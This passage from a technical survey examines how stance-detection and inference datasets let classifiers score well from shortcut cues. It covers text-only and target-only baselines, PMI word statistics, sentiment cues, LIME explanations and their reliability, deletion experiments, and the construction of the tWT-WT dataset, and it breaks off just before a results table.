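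They then called the items this classifier got right "easy" and the rest "hard", and scored three full systems on each group. The best system's accuracy fell from 86.5% on all of SNLI to 72.7% on the hard items. Some of that fall would happen even if the systems used no shortcut, because the items one classifier misses include ambiguous and mislabelled ones that other classifiers tend to miss too.

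In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers on the hypothesis alone for ten datasets. These classifiers clearly beat always guessing the majority class on six datasets and did no better on the other four. On one of the six, the hypothesis-only classifier was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the best published system that used both sentences. They recommended that every new dataset come with a hypothesis-only score.

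Stance researchers had already used text-only classifiers, but as weak baselines. *Stance Detection with Bidirectional Conditional Encoding* (2016) includes a tweet-only baseline for a target without labelled training examples, where it did worse than classifiers that also represented the target.

The test has become more useful now that dataset builders can use language models to write examples. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a hypothesis-only BERT classifier trained on SNLI correctly labeled 72% of SNLI's own test items and 88% of a set written by GPT-4. Labels can therefore be even easier to predict from text written by a language model than from text written by crowd workers.

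### Text-only scores on six Twitter datasets

Kaushal and colleagues brought the test to stance detection on a larger scale. They used a BERT model pretrained on tweets and chose among five learning rates and three training lengths. On WT–WT, they held out each healthcare merger in turn, then trained on all four and tested on the entertainment merger between Disney and Fox. These are the macro F1 scores:

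| Test merger | Text only | Text and target | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVS–Aetna | 0.673 | 0.668 | 0.753 |
| Cigna–Express Scripts | 0.703 | 0.709 | 0.712 |
| Anthem–Cigna | 0.745 | 0.746 | 0.744 |
| Aetna–Humana | 0.759 | 0.756 | 0.737 |
| Healthcare average | 0.720 | 0.720 | 0.736 |
| Disney–Fox | 0.347 | 0.433 | not available |

On the four healthcare mergers, the classifier given only the text had the same average score as the one also given the target, and it beat the human expert on two of the mergers. Always guessing the majority class scores only about 0.15.

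This is partly because each test set has a single target, so any rule that uses the target has a text-only equivalent that gives the same answers on that set. A text-only classifier does worse only when it needs the merger's name to answer correctly, as with the tweet that is hopeful about Aetna-Humana and gloomy about Anthem-Cigna. WT–WT has few such tweets. The result therefore shows that a classifier without the merger's name can match the full classifier on these tests, but not that the name would be useless on a test with more such tweets.

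Including the target raised the score on Disney–Fox by 0.086. The target may be more useful when a merger's vocabulary differs from that of the training mergers, but this result comes from one merger, with one reported score per classifier. The text-only classifier still scored more than twice the 0.161 obtained by always guessing the majority class.

Kaushal and colleagues also tested five other datasets:

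| Dataset | Accuracy: majority | Accuracy: text only | Accuracy: both | Macro F1: majority | Macro F1: text only | Macro F1: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2016 | 57.2% | 70.8% | 73.8% | 0.243 | 0.675 | 0.695 |
| Pairs of politicians | 41.9% | 67.5% | 69.1% | 0.197 | 0.654 | 0.657 |
| RumourEval 2017 | 74.2% | 78.3% | 76.9% | 0.213 | 0.543 | 0.543 |
| RumourEval 2019 | 80.8% | 84.0% | 83.6% | 0.223 | 0.577 | 0.604 |
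| Encryption debate | 86.3% | 91.6% | 90.7% | 0.464 | 0.778 | 0.755 |

Adding the target to a text-only classifier's input raised macro F1 by at most 0.027 and lowered accuracy on three of the five datasets. How far the text-only classifier beats always guessing the majority class depends heavily on the measure. On RumourEval 2019, its accuracy is only three points higher, but its macro F1 is more than twice as high, because always guessing the majority class gives an F1 of zero on the other three labels.

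The encryption dataset gives a rough idea of the noise in these figures. All its examples have the same target, so the target input carries no information, yet adding it changed macro F1 by 0.023, presumably through random variation in training. Scores on this dataset probably vary more than most because it is small; Kaushal and colleagues could still download only 1,634 of its tweets. But the gaps on SemEval-2016 and RumourEval 2019 are about the same size, and Kaushal and colleagues don't report how much scores vary across random seeds. The result for pairs of politicians is also weaker than it looks, because deleting the target removed only the name of the pair.

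Later work on SemEval-2016 indicates that the target does help classifiers, but only slightly. *Debiasing Stance Detection Models with Counterfactual Reasoning and Adversarial Bias Learning* (Yuan, Zhao and Qin, 2022) reports favour-and-against scores of 67.8 without the target and 69.2 with it, averaged over five seeds. In *Stanceformer* (2024), hiding the target lowered BERT's performance by 1.2% and that of a version pretrained on tweets by 1.6%.

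### How much the target alone gives away

None of these comparisons includes a target-only classifier, but for SemEval-2016 the label counts are enough to work out its score. Yuan and colleagues print the share of each label for each target, and multiplying by the number of tweets gives the counts for the test set:

| Target | Tweets | Favour | Against | None | Most common label in training | Correct guesses |
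|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atheism | 220 | 32 | 160 | 28 | against (59%) | 160 |
| Climate change is a real concern | 169 | 123 | 11 | 35 | favour (54%) | 123 |
| Feminist movement | 285 | 58 | 183 | 44 | against (49%) | 183 |
| Hillary Clinton | 295 | 45 | 172 | 78 | against (57%) | 172 |
| Legalization of abortion | 280 | 46 | 189 | 45 | against (54%) | 189 |
| All | 1,249 | 304 | 715 | 230 | against (48%) | 827 |

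The rule with the pooled SemEval score of 65.2 guesses each target's most common training label and gets 827 of the 1,249 tweets right, or 66%. Always answering "against" gets 715 right, or 57%. The entire difference of 112 tweets comes from the climate change target.

Kaushal and colleagues' text-only classifier, a pretrained language model, got about 884 tweets right, only about 57 more than a rule that uses the target alone. Their full classifier, which uses both the text and the target, got about 922 right. Compared with always answering "against", using the target alone gets 112 more tweets right, the text alone about 169 more, and both together about 207 more. The separate gains add up to more than the joint gain because a text-only classifier can often infer the target from the tweet.

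Accuracy overstates the performance of the target-only rule, which never predicts "none". Its macro F1 over the three labels is about 0.43, far below the text-only classifier's 0.675. Yuan and colleagues report 67% for the same rule and note that this is comparable to BERT with the target. They corrected only for leakage from the text and left leakage from the target to future work.

A dataset can be balanced overall and still have targets that help predict the labels. X-Stance has about 67,000 comments on more than 150 political questions, almost evenly split between favour and against. On the same measure as before, the average of the favour and against F1 scores, always answering with one label scores 33.9, but answering with each question's most common label scores 62.9. Vamvas and Sennrich also trained a multilingual BERT on the questions alone, and it scored 64.2. Its score fell to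 51.1 on new questions and to 48.6 on questions from new topics, which is about chance for two labels. Testing on unseen targets therefore removed the target-only shortcut, but it lowered the text-only classifier's score much less, from 73.2 on known questions to 67.8 on new ones and 69.3 on new topics.

Newer datasets still have the problem. *Zero-Shot Stance Detection in the Wild* (2026) presents a collection of 70,931 texts and gives the label counts for its ten most frequent targets. The target Cheng Yi has 710 support labels, 54 neutral and one against. Across the ten targets, guessing each target's most common label is right 60% of the time, compared with 46% for always guessing "support".

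### Whether the full classifier ignores the target

A small gap between the text-only and full scores does not show that the full classifier ignores the target. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes, in a discussion of related tests, that success with part of the input shows that a cue exists but not that models use it. Finding out whether the full classifier ignores the target requires testing that classifier directly, for example by changing one input and checking whether its answer changes.

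Vamvas and Sennrich did this by keeping the comments in place and shuffling the questions at test time:

| Test set | Text only | Text and question | Same classifier, questions shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known questions | 73.2 | 76.6 | 56.0 |
| New questions, known topics | 67.8 | 68.4 | 47.7 |
| New topics | 69.3 | 69.9 | 48.5 |

The full classifier beat the text-only one by 0.6 points on new topics but lost more than 21 points when given the wrong question, so it was clearly using the question.

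The drop on known questions could also occur if a classifier simply added a score for the comment to a score for how people usually answer the question, because shuffling would give it the usual answer to a different question. This is a poor explanation for the results on new topics, where the question alone predicts nothing and swapping it should make little difference to such a classifier. The tested classifier had probably learned something about how comments and questions fit together, even though a text-only classifier could score almost as well without it.

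Two classifiers with the same score may also be right about different texts. One classifier's lead in correct answers equals the number of items only it gets right (gains) minus the number only the other gets right (losses). The full classifier's lead of 38 tweets on SemEval-2016 could come from 38 gains and no losses, or from 138 gains and 100 losses. In the second case the target affects the outcome for 238 tweets, but the totals don't show this. Anyone running this test should therefore keep the individual predictions.

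### When the text really does show the stance

A high text-only score may also be legitimate. *Can We Identify Stance Without Target Arguments?* (Li and Scarton, 2023) makes this argument for replies to rumours on Twitter. Someone who answers a rumour with "Fake news" or "This is false" is denying it, whatever the rumour was.

To measure how often a reply's stance is clear without its target, two annotators read replies from RumourEval 2019 without the tweets that started the conversations. They labelled each reply's stance and said whether they needed the original tweet to infer it. A reply counted as target-independent only if they said they didn't need the tweet and their label matched the official one. In the test set, 72% of denials, 30% of queries and 13% of supporting replies were target-independent. None of the 50 sampled comments were. The annotators agreed on 72.5% of the replies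 (kappa 0.565), so the distinction between target-independent and target-dependent replies is not clear-cut.

Li and Scarton then scored the classifiers on each kind separately, using a weighted F2 that favours recall over precision and gives most weight to the support and deny classes.

| Classifier | All replies | Target not needed | Target needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.477 | 0.749 | 0.346 |
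| Text and original tweet | 0.435 | 0.635 | 0.329 |

These results partly support the objection. Much of the text-only classifier's success comes from replies that people can also judge without the rumour. On denials, it scored 0.894 where the target was unnecessary and 0.206 where it was needed. Deleting every reply like "This is false" would remove a common kind of real reply from the dataset.

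The full classifier, however, did no better than the text-only one on replies that need the original tweet, where it should have had an advantage. When Li and Scarton replaced the original tweet with one about another rumour, the full classifier kept 83% of its "deny" answers on those replies. So some replies in the dataset legitimately show their stance in the text alone, but the classifier also ignores the target when it matters. An overall text-only score cannot distinguish between these two problems.

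Rumour replies and SemEval tweets differ in whether the label would stay correct if the target changed. "This is false" remains a denial under almost any rumour, because a reply's target is the tweet it answers. A SemEval tweet has no such built-in target. A tweet attacking Hillary Clinton over her emails is clearly against her, but the label "against" becomes wrong if the target is changed to atheism. Yuan and colleagues show a BERT classifier making this mistake. The objection from rumour replies therefore applies to other datasets only to the extent that their texts, like replies, keep the same label when the target changes.

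Poliak and colleagues make a similar distinction in natural language inference. A classifier that uses background knowledge about the world may be doing part of the task, whereas one that uses statistical irregularities in the dataset is not. To tell which is happening, a builder can have people label a sample without the targets, as Li and Scarton did. If the text-only classifier correctly labels many items that people can't, it is probably using something other than the stance in the text.

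Some datasets have no targets by design. For *LASTIST*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 563,299 sentences from the press releases of two Korean parties and labelled them pro-left or pro-right according to the party. The task is to classify the text alone, so a high score would not in itself be suspicious, although it could come from a party's house style. Scores still need to be compared with a majority-class baseline. Their BERT-based classifier had an accuracy of 66.6% and a macro F1 of 0.372. If the test set has the same mix of labels as the whole dataset, always answering "pro-left" would score about 70% and 0.41.

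### Why a low text-only score does not clear a dataset

A shortcut may need both inputs. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by adding code words to SNLI, one to each premise (A, C or E) and one to each hypothesis (B, D or F):

| | B | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

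Each code word appears equally often with every label, so the code word in one sentence doesn't help predict the label by itself. A classifier given both sentences can determine the label from the pair of code words and score 100% without using anything else in either sentence. The randomly paired comments and topics in VAST are a less artificial case.

Feng and colleagues also found a similar pattern in the original SNLI data. A hypothesis-only BERT classified 70.1% of the items correctly. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised its accuracy to 74.6%, which amounts to solving 15% of the items it had missed. For instance, no person would infer a contradiction from the noun "camera" alone, but it helped the model label "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction, apparently because children in the training premises smile at cameras.

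A low text-only score can also mean that the classifier was too weak to find the cue, or that the cue did not carry over to the test set. The second reason may explain why text-only BERT scored just 0.347 on Disney–Fox after training on healthcare mergers. A word that reliably predicts stance on mergers between insurers may not do so for film studios, so the low score does not show that the healthcare data are free of such cues.

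Finally, the full classifier may also perform poorly. In the later rounds of *Adversarial NLI* (2019), whose examples people wrote to fool existing models, a full classifier did little better than a hypothesis-only one. Very difficult test items or poor training data could have explained this. But a model trained on the same data scored about 86% on MultiNLI, so difficult test items were the better explanation. If all the scores on a stance dataset are close to the majority-class baseline, researchers need a similar check before deciding whether the dataset is at fault.

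### Reading the scores together

The scores are most informative as a set, with each pattern suggesting a different follow-up:

| Pattern | Likely meaning | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only close to full, both far above the majority class | The test rewards little use of the target | Shuffle the targets at test time, and have people label a sample without them |
| Target-only far above the majority class | Labels are unevenly spread over targets | Score each target separately, and test on unseen targets |
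| Full clearly above both text-only and target-only | The classifier relates the inputs, or only adds up two cues | Test texts whose label changes with the target |
| Text-only and target-only near the majority class, full high | The task needs both inputs, or a shortcut does | Score each label separately, and look for mismatched pairs |
| All near the majority class | The labels are noisy, the classifier is weak or the test is very hard | Measure human performance, and try a stronger classifier |

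A difference between the scores with the full input and with the target or text removed is meaningful only if it is larger than the spread between random seeds. The comparison should use both accuracy and macro F1, since always guessing the majority class can give high accuracy but low macro F1. If the test set has only one target, the text-only and full scores may agree simply because the target is the same in every example.

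A new classifier with 74% accuracy on SemEval-2016 scores 17 points above the majority-class baseline, but only about 8 points above a rule that doesn't use the tweet and 3 points above a classifier that isn't given the target.

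## Finding the words and sentiment a classifier relies on

A high text-only score shows that the label can be predicted from the wording, but not which words make this possible. Dataset statistics identify words that occur more often with one label, whether or not a classifier uses them. Model explanations estimate which words influenced a classifier's predictions, but they don't show whether those words are good evidence of stance. An audit needs both, because a word is a shortcut only if the classifier relies on it and it doesn't justify the label.

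### Counting which words go with which labels

The usual dataset statistic is pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log₂ [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 tweets, of which 1,000 refute a merger. The word "block" occurs in 218 of the refuting tweets and 282 of the others. Then p(word, label) is 0.0218, p(word) is 0.05 and p(label) is 0.1. The ratio of p(word, label) to p(word) × p(label) is 0.0218 / 0.005 = 4.36, so the PMI, which is the base-2 logarithm of this ratio, is about 2.1. Of the tweets containing "block", 43.6% refute the merger, compared with 10% of all tweets.

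PMI overrates rare words. A word that occurs in only three tweets, all refuting, has a ratio of 10 and a PMI of 3.3, although three tweets are weak evidence. To counter this, Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to each raw count. With four labels, "block" would then have 318 of its 900 counts under refute (35%) and the rare word 103 of 403 (26%), so "block" would rank higher.

Kaushal and colleagues followed this procedure on the healthcare tweets in WT–WT, after removing very common words. These are the top five words for each label, starting with the most frequent, with the share of that label's tweets in which each occurs:

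| Label | Words |
|---|---|
| Support | billion (26.2%), close (6.4%), approve (5.1%), approves (3.3%), shareholder (0.7%) |
| Refute | block (21.8%), blocked (5.5%), blocks (4.8%), sues (4.3%), urges (3.0%) |
| Comment | merger (29.3%), healthcare (11.8%), ceo (3.7%), trial (3.4%), mean (2.3%) |
| Unrelated | bid (19.0%), agreement (16.7%), merge (11.3%), stocks (3.4%), size (2.6%) |

Some of these cues are very common. "Block" occurs in 21.8% of WT–WT's refuting tweets, whereas in SNLI none of the five words most strongly tied to contradiction occurs in more than 3.2% of the contradictions. Even so, "block", "blocks" and "blocked" together cover at most 32% of the refuting tweets, so a classifier that does well on this label must also use other cues. Kaushal and colleagues don't report how often "block" occurs under the other labels, so the worked example uses an invented count.

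The list can also miss negation, which was one of the main cues in SNLI, because common-word filters often remove "not" and "no". PMI treats each word separately, so it cannot show that "block" means something different after "refuses to". Pooling several targets also mixes label leakage with target leakage. For example, Anthem–Cigna has far more refute labels than support labels, so any word common in tweets about that merger will look like a sign of refutation. Computing PMI separately for each target avoids this.

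The same check is worth running on punctuation and length. In RumourEval 2019, more than 75% of the "query" replies contain a question mark, compared with 11% of the rest. A question mark multiplies the odds that a reply is a query by almost seven. If one reply in ten were a query, though, only about 43% of replies with a question mark would be queries. A classifier could rely heavily on this cue and still need others to tell real queries from rhetorical questions.

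### Sentiment as a cue

To look for a link between sentiment and stance in WT–WT, Kaushal and colleagues scored every tweet from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive) with a model trained on film reviews. The average score was 0.237 for support, 0.657 for refute, 0.492 for comment and 0.485 for unrelated. Given the variances they report, the support and refute averages are about 1.6 standard deviations apart, a large gap.

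Supporting tweets come out as negative and refuting ones as positive, the opposite of what one would expect. Kaushal and colleagues describe the result the same way in their text, so it isn't just an error in one number. They may have reversed the scale or swapped the labels. The result could also be real, since "support" in WT–WT means predicting that a merger will happen, and people can do that angrily. A classifier can exploit the difference in sentiment whichever way it runs, but anyone writing test examples to target it should recompute the scores first.

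Their evidence for RumourEval 2019 is weaker. They report that 75% of the "deny" replies score below 0.1 for sentiment but give no figure for the other replies. People responding to rumours about deaths or attacks may write negatively whatever their stance.

The SemEval-2016 tweets provide a better test because people labelled their sentiment. The sentiment-only rule that Mohammad and colleagues tried, which picks the better way of matching sentiment to stance for each target, gives very different results from one target to another:

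| Target | Most common stance | Sentiment alone | Word and character sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atheism | 42.1 | 65.8 | 65.2 |
| Climate change is a real concern | 42.1 | 34.3 | 42.4 |
| Feminist movement | 39.1 | 61.7 | 57.5 |
| Hillary Clinton | 36.8 | 62.2 | 58.6 |
| Legalization of abortion | 40.3 | 41.3 | 66.4 |
| Average over targets | 40.1 | 53.1 | 58.0 |
| All tweets pooled | 65.2 | 57.2 | 69.0 |

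Sentiment alone beats a trained classifier on three of the five targets. On abortion it is barely better than always giving the most common stance, and on climate change it is worse. An auditor who looked only at the pooled score would miss these differences and conclude that sentiment is useless as a cue, although it is a strong one for atheism and Clinton.

Adding features from sentiment dictionaries to the trained classifier lowered its average stance score from 58.0 to 56.4. The same features raised its score at predicting sentiment from 70.2 to 76.4. The stance classifier may still use sentiment, since it can already pick up words such as "love" and "disgusting" from its word sequences.

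Sentiment stops being useful when the opinion is about something other than the target, as with praise for Jeb Bush when the target is Donald Trump. These scores are averages over the five targets:

| Method | Opinion about the target | Opinion about something else |
|---|---|---|
| Most common stance | 44.1 | 28.6 |
| Sentiment alone | 61.0 | 30.0 |
| Trained classifier | 62.5 | 37.9 |

Part of the fall comes from the mix of labels, because many tweets about something other than the target are labelled "neither", and the baseline falls too. But sentiment's lead over the baseline also shrinks, from 17 points to about 1, and the trained classifier's lead halves from 18 points to 9. The difficulty is in working out what an opinion about one thing implies about another, rather than in recognising the sentiment. A classifier trained to predict sentiment scored 75.8 when the opinion was about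 the target and 76.2 when it was not.

### Explaining one prediction with LIME

PMI describes the data, so it can't show whether a trained classifier uses a word. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method for this called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). It needs only the classifier's output, so it works on any model. To explain one prediction, LIME

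1. makes many copies of the text, each with some words deleted at random
2. runs the classifier on each copy and records the probability of the label in question
3. gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original
4. fits a linear model that predicts the probability from which words are left

The fit minimises the sum of π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² over all copies, where f(z) is the classifier's probability for copy z, g(z) is the linear model's prediction and π(z) is the copy's weight. The explanation consists of the words with the largest coefficients. A positive coefficient means the word raises the classifier's probability for the label.

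Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that separates newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. The classifier was 94% accurate, but LIME's explanations showed that it relied on words unrelated to religion, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those are about atheism. Calculating PMI would also have identified this word, but only an explanation of the model could show that the classifier used it.

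A linear model cannot represent two words that work together, and this matters for stance. Take the tweet "Judge does not block merger" and two invented classifiers. One has learned that "block" means refute unless "not" is there too, and the other answers refute whenever it finds "block". Their probabilities of refute are:

| Words left in the copy | Handles negation | Uses the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
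| "not" and "block" | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| "block" only | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| "not" only | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If all four copies are weighted equally, each coefficient is the average probability with the word minus the average without it. For the shortcut classifier, "block" gets +0.8 and "not" gets 0. For the classifier that handles negation, "block" gets +0.4 and "not" gets −0.4. "Block" has a large positive coefficient even in the classifier that reads the tweet correctly, and only the coefficient of "not" shows the difference between the two classifiers. A list of high-scoring words is not enough to show that a classifier uses shortcuts.

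LIME can also help test whether the classifier uses the target. It can be run twice on the same tweet, deleting words only from the tweet, first with Aetna–Humana as the target and then with Anthem–Cigna. If the coefficients are the same both times, the classifier is probably ignoring the target on that tweet.

### How far to trust the coefficients

LIME is still commonly used. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 practitioners, of whom seven had used LIME and eight had used SHAP, another method that scores words by changing the input. But LIME's results depend on settings that have no obviously right value.

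One such setting is how quickly a copy's weight falls as more words are removed. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, proved that LIME gives sensible explanations for linear models and simple decision trees, but they found no principled way to choose this setting. In one of their experiments, changing it turned the coefficient of the word "came" from negative to positive.

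The number of copies also affects the explanations. In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) explained the same predictions using 1,000 to 7,000 copies and compared the results with those from the default of 5,000. On average, similarity was 16% to 28.5% below a perfect match, and the differences were largest for long documents. They consider 500 copies too few.

Other explanation methods have biases too. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained two BERT-type models on strings of words and punctuation with random labels, so there was nothing to learn. All six explanation methods they tried, including LIME, still favoured certain positions or symbols. Stance researchers could run a similar control by shuffling the labels, retraining the classifier and explaining it again. Any word that still ranks high probably does so because of the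 explanation method or the pretrained model, since the shuffled labels carry no information.

Kamp and colleagues also trained models to recognise sentences that state a cause. When they applied LIME to BERT, it mostly picked out causal verbs such as "produce" and "influence". For the newer ModernBERT, they used integrated gradients, a method based on the model's internal gradients, which also picked out punctuation and topic words such as "climate" and "emissions". Because both the model and the method differ, it's unclear which caused the difference in results. Both models scored above 0.98, so topic words in an explanation don't always mean that a classifier is failing.

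Recent stance papers mostly use explanations to illustrate a new system rather than to audit a dataset. *Rationale-Guided Knowledge Distillation for Cross-Lingual Stance Detection* (2026) applies integrated gradients to the comment "They hold social gatherings, why should they be excluded?", where the target is giving foreigners the vote in local elections. The word "excluded" led the baseline to the wrong label, while the new system used the whole phrase and predicted "favour". This is a convincing example of a lexical shortcut, but the analysis covers only two cases, so it gives little evidence of how common the error is. *Towards Transparent Stance Detection* (2025) uses a language model to extract the phrases that bear on the stance. These are easier to read than word scores, but extracting a phrase does not measure how much it influenced a prediction.

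Combining explanations with deletion is more reliable. *Assessing the Performance of AI Models in Misinformation Detection* (2026) does this for ten models trained on tweets labelled with the help of 102 keywords. These keywords made up 10.2% to 22.4% of the most influential features, depending on the model. The study then removed all 102 keywords and measured how much accuracy remained. The equivalent for a stance dataset is to delete the suspect words from the training and test data, retrain the classifier, and measure how far its score falls.

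### What argument-mining classifiers rely on

Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues did the most thorough study of this kind on stance-labelled data, using both LIME and deletion. They trained BERT on the UKP corpus, holding out one topic at a time, and gave it each sentence without the topic. It averaged 0.642 macro F1 over the eight topics, slightly above the best earlier result of 0.633.

They began with 19 short texts, mostly from exercises for a critical-thinking course, and their best classifier got seven wrong. The errors tended to be on everyday subjects or on factual-sounding language. On a sentence about guns, the word "guns" counted for more than "if", which is a better sign of an argument. Nineteen texts are too few to prove anything, so they went on to add up the LIME weights over all the development sentences for each topic. Three annotators sorted the 20 words with the largest totals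 into four groups:

- topic words, such as "reactors" or "wage"
- argument words, such as "if" and "because"
- stance words, such as "uncomfortable" for school uniforms
- other words, such as "the"

Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues report that 62.5% of the top 20 words were topic words, but their printed lists don't match this figure. Of the roughly 150 words listed, 53 (35%) are topic words, 32 are stance words, 19 are argument words and 46 are other words. Topic words are the largest group for five of the eight topics, which is also 62.5%, so the reported figure may be a share of topics rather than of words. The lists support the claim that topic words far outnumber argument words, but not the claim that topic words make up most of the top 20.

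The lists also favour common words because the weights are totals, not averages. When Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues corrected for frequency, argument words almost vanished from the top 20, and rare stance words moved up. Many topic words remained for every topic except cloning, where the classifier had its best score, 0.715. They take this as a hint that relying less on topic words would help. But the pattern is weak, since the classifier still scored 0.703 on marijuana, where the uncorrected list has eight topic words and one argument word.

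Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues used only 500 copies per explanation, a number Burger and colleagues consider too small, but argue that adding up the weights over hundreds of sentences limits the problem. That is reasonable for random error, which tends to average out. Their texts are also single sentences, which need fewer copies than long documents. But adding up the weights does not reduce errors that go in the same direction every time, such as those from a poor choice of weighting.

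### Removing the topic words

In their deletion experiment, which doesn't depend on LIME, they replaced all nouns, verbs and adjectives with a placeholder, leaving closed-class words such as "if", "because" and "not", and retrained the classifier. A second version also kept 67 nouns, verbs and adjectives that occur in all eight topics, including "policy", "cause" and "support". The classifier averaged 0.481 on UKP in the first version and 0.501 in the second.

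The score of 0.481 is surprisingly high, since always answering "no argument" would get about 0.24. On abortion, closed-class words alone scored 0.472 and the full classifier scored 0.473, so the nouns, verbs and adjectives it learned from the other seven topics barely helped.

Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues then tested classifiers trained only on UKP on two other datasets, one of sentences from debates about vaccination and one of Wikipedia sentences on 50 topics collected by IBM:

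| Test data | All words | Closed-class and 67 shared words | Trained on the test topic or dataset too |
|---|---|---|---|
| UKP, held-out topic (three labels) | 0.642 | 0.501 | 0.665 |
| Vaccination debates (two labels) | 0.504 | 0.569 | 0.856 |
| IBM (two labels) | 0.656 | 0.670 | 0.813 |

Removing most of the vocabulary made the classifier much worse on UKP but better on both other datasets. This suggests that some words that help on a held-out UKP topic are tied to the subjects in UKP. Its topics overlap enough that words learned on one can help on another. For example, words about crime could carry over from the death penalty to gun control.

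The vaccination result is more convincing than the IBM result. The IBM gain is only 0.014 and could be chance, since the full classifier's average on UKP varied by about 0.011 between random seeds. The results for vaccination and IBM don't include a measure of this variation. Both gains are also small relative to the gap that remains. On vaccination, the restricted classifier closes about 18% of the gap to a classifier also trained on that dataset, and on IBM it closes about 9%.

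The scores on the two new datasets also don't measure whether a classifier can tell pro from con. Both datasets have only two labels, so Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues merged "argument for" and "argument against" before testing. The datasets also define their positive label differently. The vaccination data count any opinionated statement about vaccination as a claim, while UKP requires a reason, so some of the errors come from the change in definition rather than from topic words.

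Nor does the fall from 0.642 to 0.501 measure how much of the UKP score was due to shortcuts. Deleting every noun, verb and adjective also removes words like "murder" and "uncomfortable", which legitimately express a stance. (*Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining* does the reverse and removes function words across 17 datasets.)

Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues also tested multi-task training, in which one network learns several related tasks at once, because earlier work had suggested it makes models less sensitive to spurious correlations. They added the IBM data, the vaccination data and a dataset of argument quality, separately and together. The scores stayed between 0.641 and 0.644. With or without the extra tasks, nouns, verbs and adjectives got about 40% more LIME weight than their share of the sentence would suggest. Argument words gained weight for "argument against" but lost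 it for "argument for", though correcting for frequency removed the loss. So multi-task training did not reliably get the classifier to use better evidence.

### Deciding whether a flagged word is spurious

Neither PMI nor LIME shows whether a word is a legitimate reason for a label. To judge this, Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues use a criterion from Wang and Culotta's *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020), which counts a correlation as genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to be a determining factor in the label. In Wang and Culotta's film-review data, the correlation between "Spielberg" and positive reviews is spurious because the name itself doesn't make a review positive.

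Wang and Culotta also compared the label of each sentence containing a suspect word with the label of the sentence that had the most similar context but lacked the word. A positive phrase about the direction of "Spielberg" was paired with an equally positive one about "Kevin", so the name made no difference. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" was paired with "it's rare to see a movie that", which had the opposite label, so "refreshing" seemed to matter. Good matches are often hard to find, so they used the results to train a second classifier that labels words as spurious or genuine. It scored between 0.66 and 0.82, where guessing scores 0.5, which is good enough to suggest words for a person to check but not to replace the person. Two people who labelled the words by hand agreed on about 96% of them.

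They worked on sentiment and toxic language, which have no target. For stance, the matched sentences need to share a target, and a person judging the word needs to know what it is.

Many words also can't be classed simply as spurious or not. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) separates words irrelevant to the label from words that are necessary but not sufficient. In WT–WT, "billion" is probably irrelevant, because replacing the price of a deal with "large" wouldn't change whether the author expects it to go through. "Block" is necessary in a tweet like "Judge will block merger", because replacing it with "approve" changes the correct label. It isn't sufficient, because the judge may refuse to block the merger, or the tweet may be about two mergers.

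*Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) discusses a stricter view, that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious in language understanding. On that view, the correlations for "block" and "billion" are both spurious. Removing all such correlations may be a useful goal when building a dataset, since it prevents a classifier from scoring well by counting words. But the view is a poor standard for judging a classifier, which has to use "block" to understand the tweet.

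To test an irrelevant word, an auditor can replace it and check that the classifier's answer stays the same. Replacing a necessary word should change the answer, so the auditor has to keep that word and change the rest of the text, or the target, until the correct label is different. Changing the rest of the text can introduce new difficulties. Joshi and colleagues tested a large language-inference model on pairs of sentences that share most of their words but where one does not follow from the other. The model was right on 93.6% of such pairs from ordinary data but only 56.2% of those from a set built to expose reliance on shared words. That set also contained unusual grammar, so the grammar may have caused some of the errors. Changing only the target avoids this problem because the text stays the same.

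## Building examples in which the same text takes different labels

If a dataset pairs the same text with several targets and gives each pair a different label, a classifier can't determine the label from the text alone. Suppose a tweet appears three times, once with a merger it supports, once with a merger it refutes and once with an unrelated merger. A classifier that doesn't see the target predicts the same label all three times, so it is right at most once.

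The same reasoning gives a ceiling on a text-only classifier's accuracy across a whole dataset. The ceiling is the number of pairs that have their text's most frequent label, divided by the total number of pairs. So few tweets in WT–WT have a second target that its ceiling is at least 97.9%, which in practice is no limit.

### From WT–WT to tWT–WT

Kaushal and colleagues set out to lower that ceiling without collecting new tweets. They built tWT–WT from WT–WT in three steps:

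1. They gave each of the five mergers a negated twin. A tweet that supports a merger got a copy labelled "refute" for the twin, and a tweet that refutes it got a copy labelled "support".
2. They swapped targets. If a tweet had only one target and its label wasn't "unrelated", they added a copy with a different merger and the label "unrelated".
3. They balanced the other two labels by copying a random half of the "comment" pairs and three quarters of the "unrelated" pairs to the negated target, with the label unchanged.

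The first step also removes any link between sentiment and stance, because each opinionated tweet appears once labeled support and once labeled refute. The resulting dataset has 111,596 pairs, with support, refute, comment and unrelated in a ratio of roughly 1:1:3:5.

Kaushal and colleagues then repeated their earlier experiment, holding out one merger at a time together with its negated twin. The accuracies below come from the code repository they released. The last column is derived from the macro F1 they report for always guessing the majority class. With four labels, a constant guess that is right on a share p of the pairs has a macro F1 of p / (2(1 + p)), which can be solved for p.

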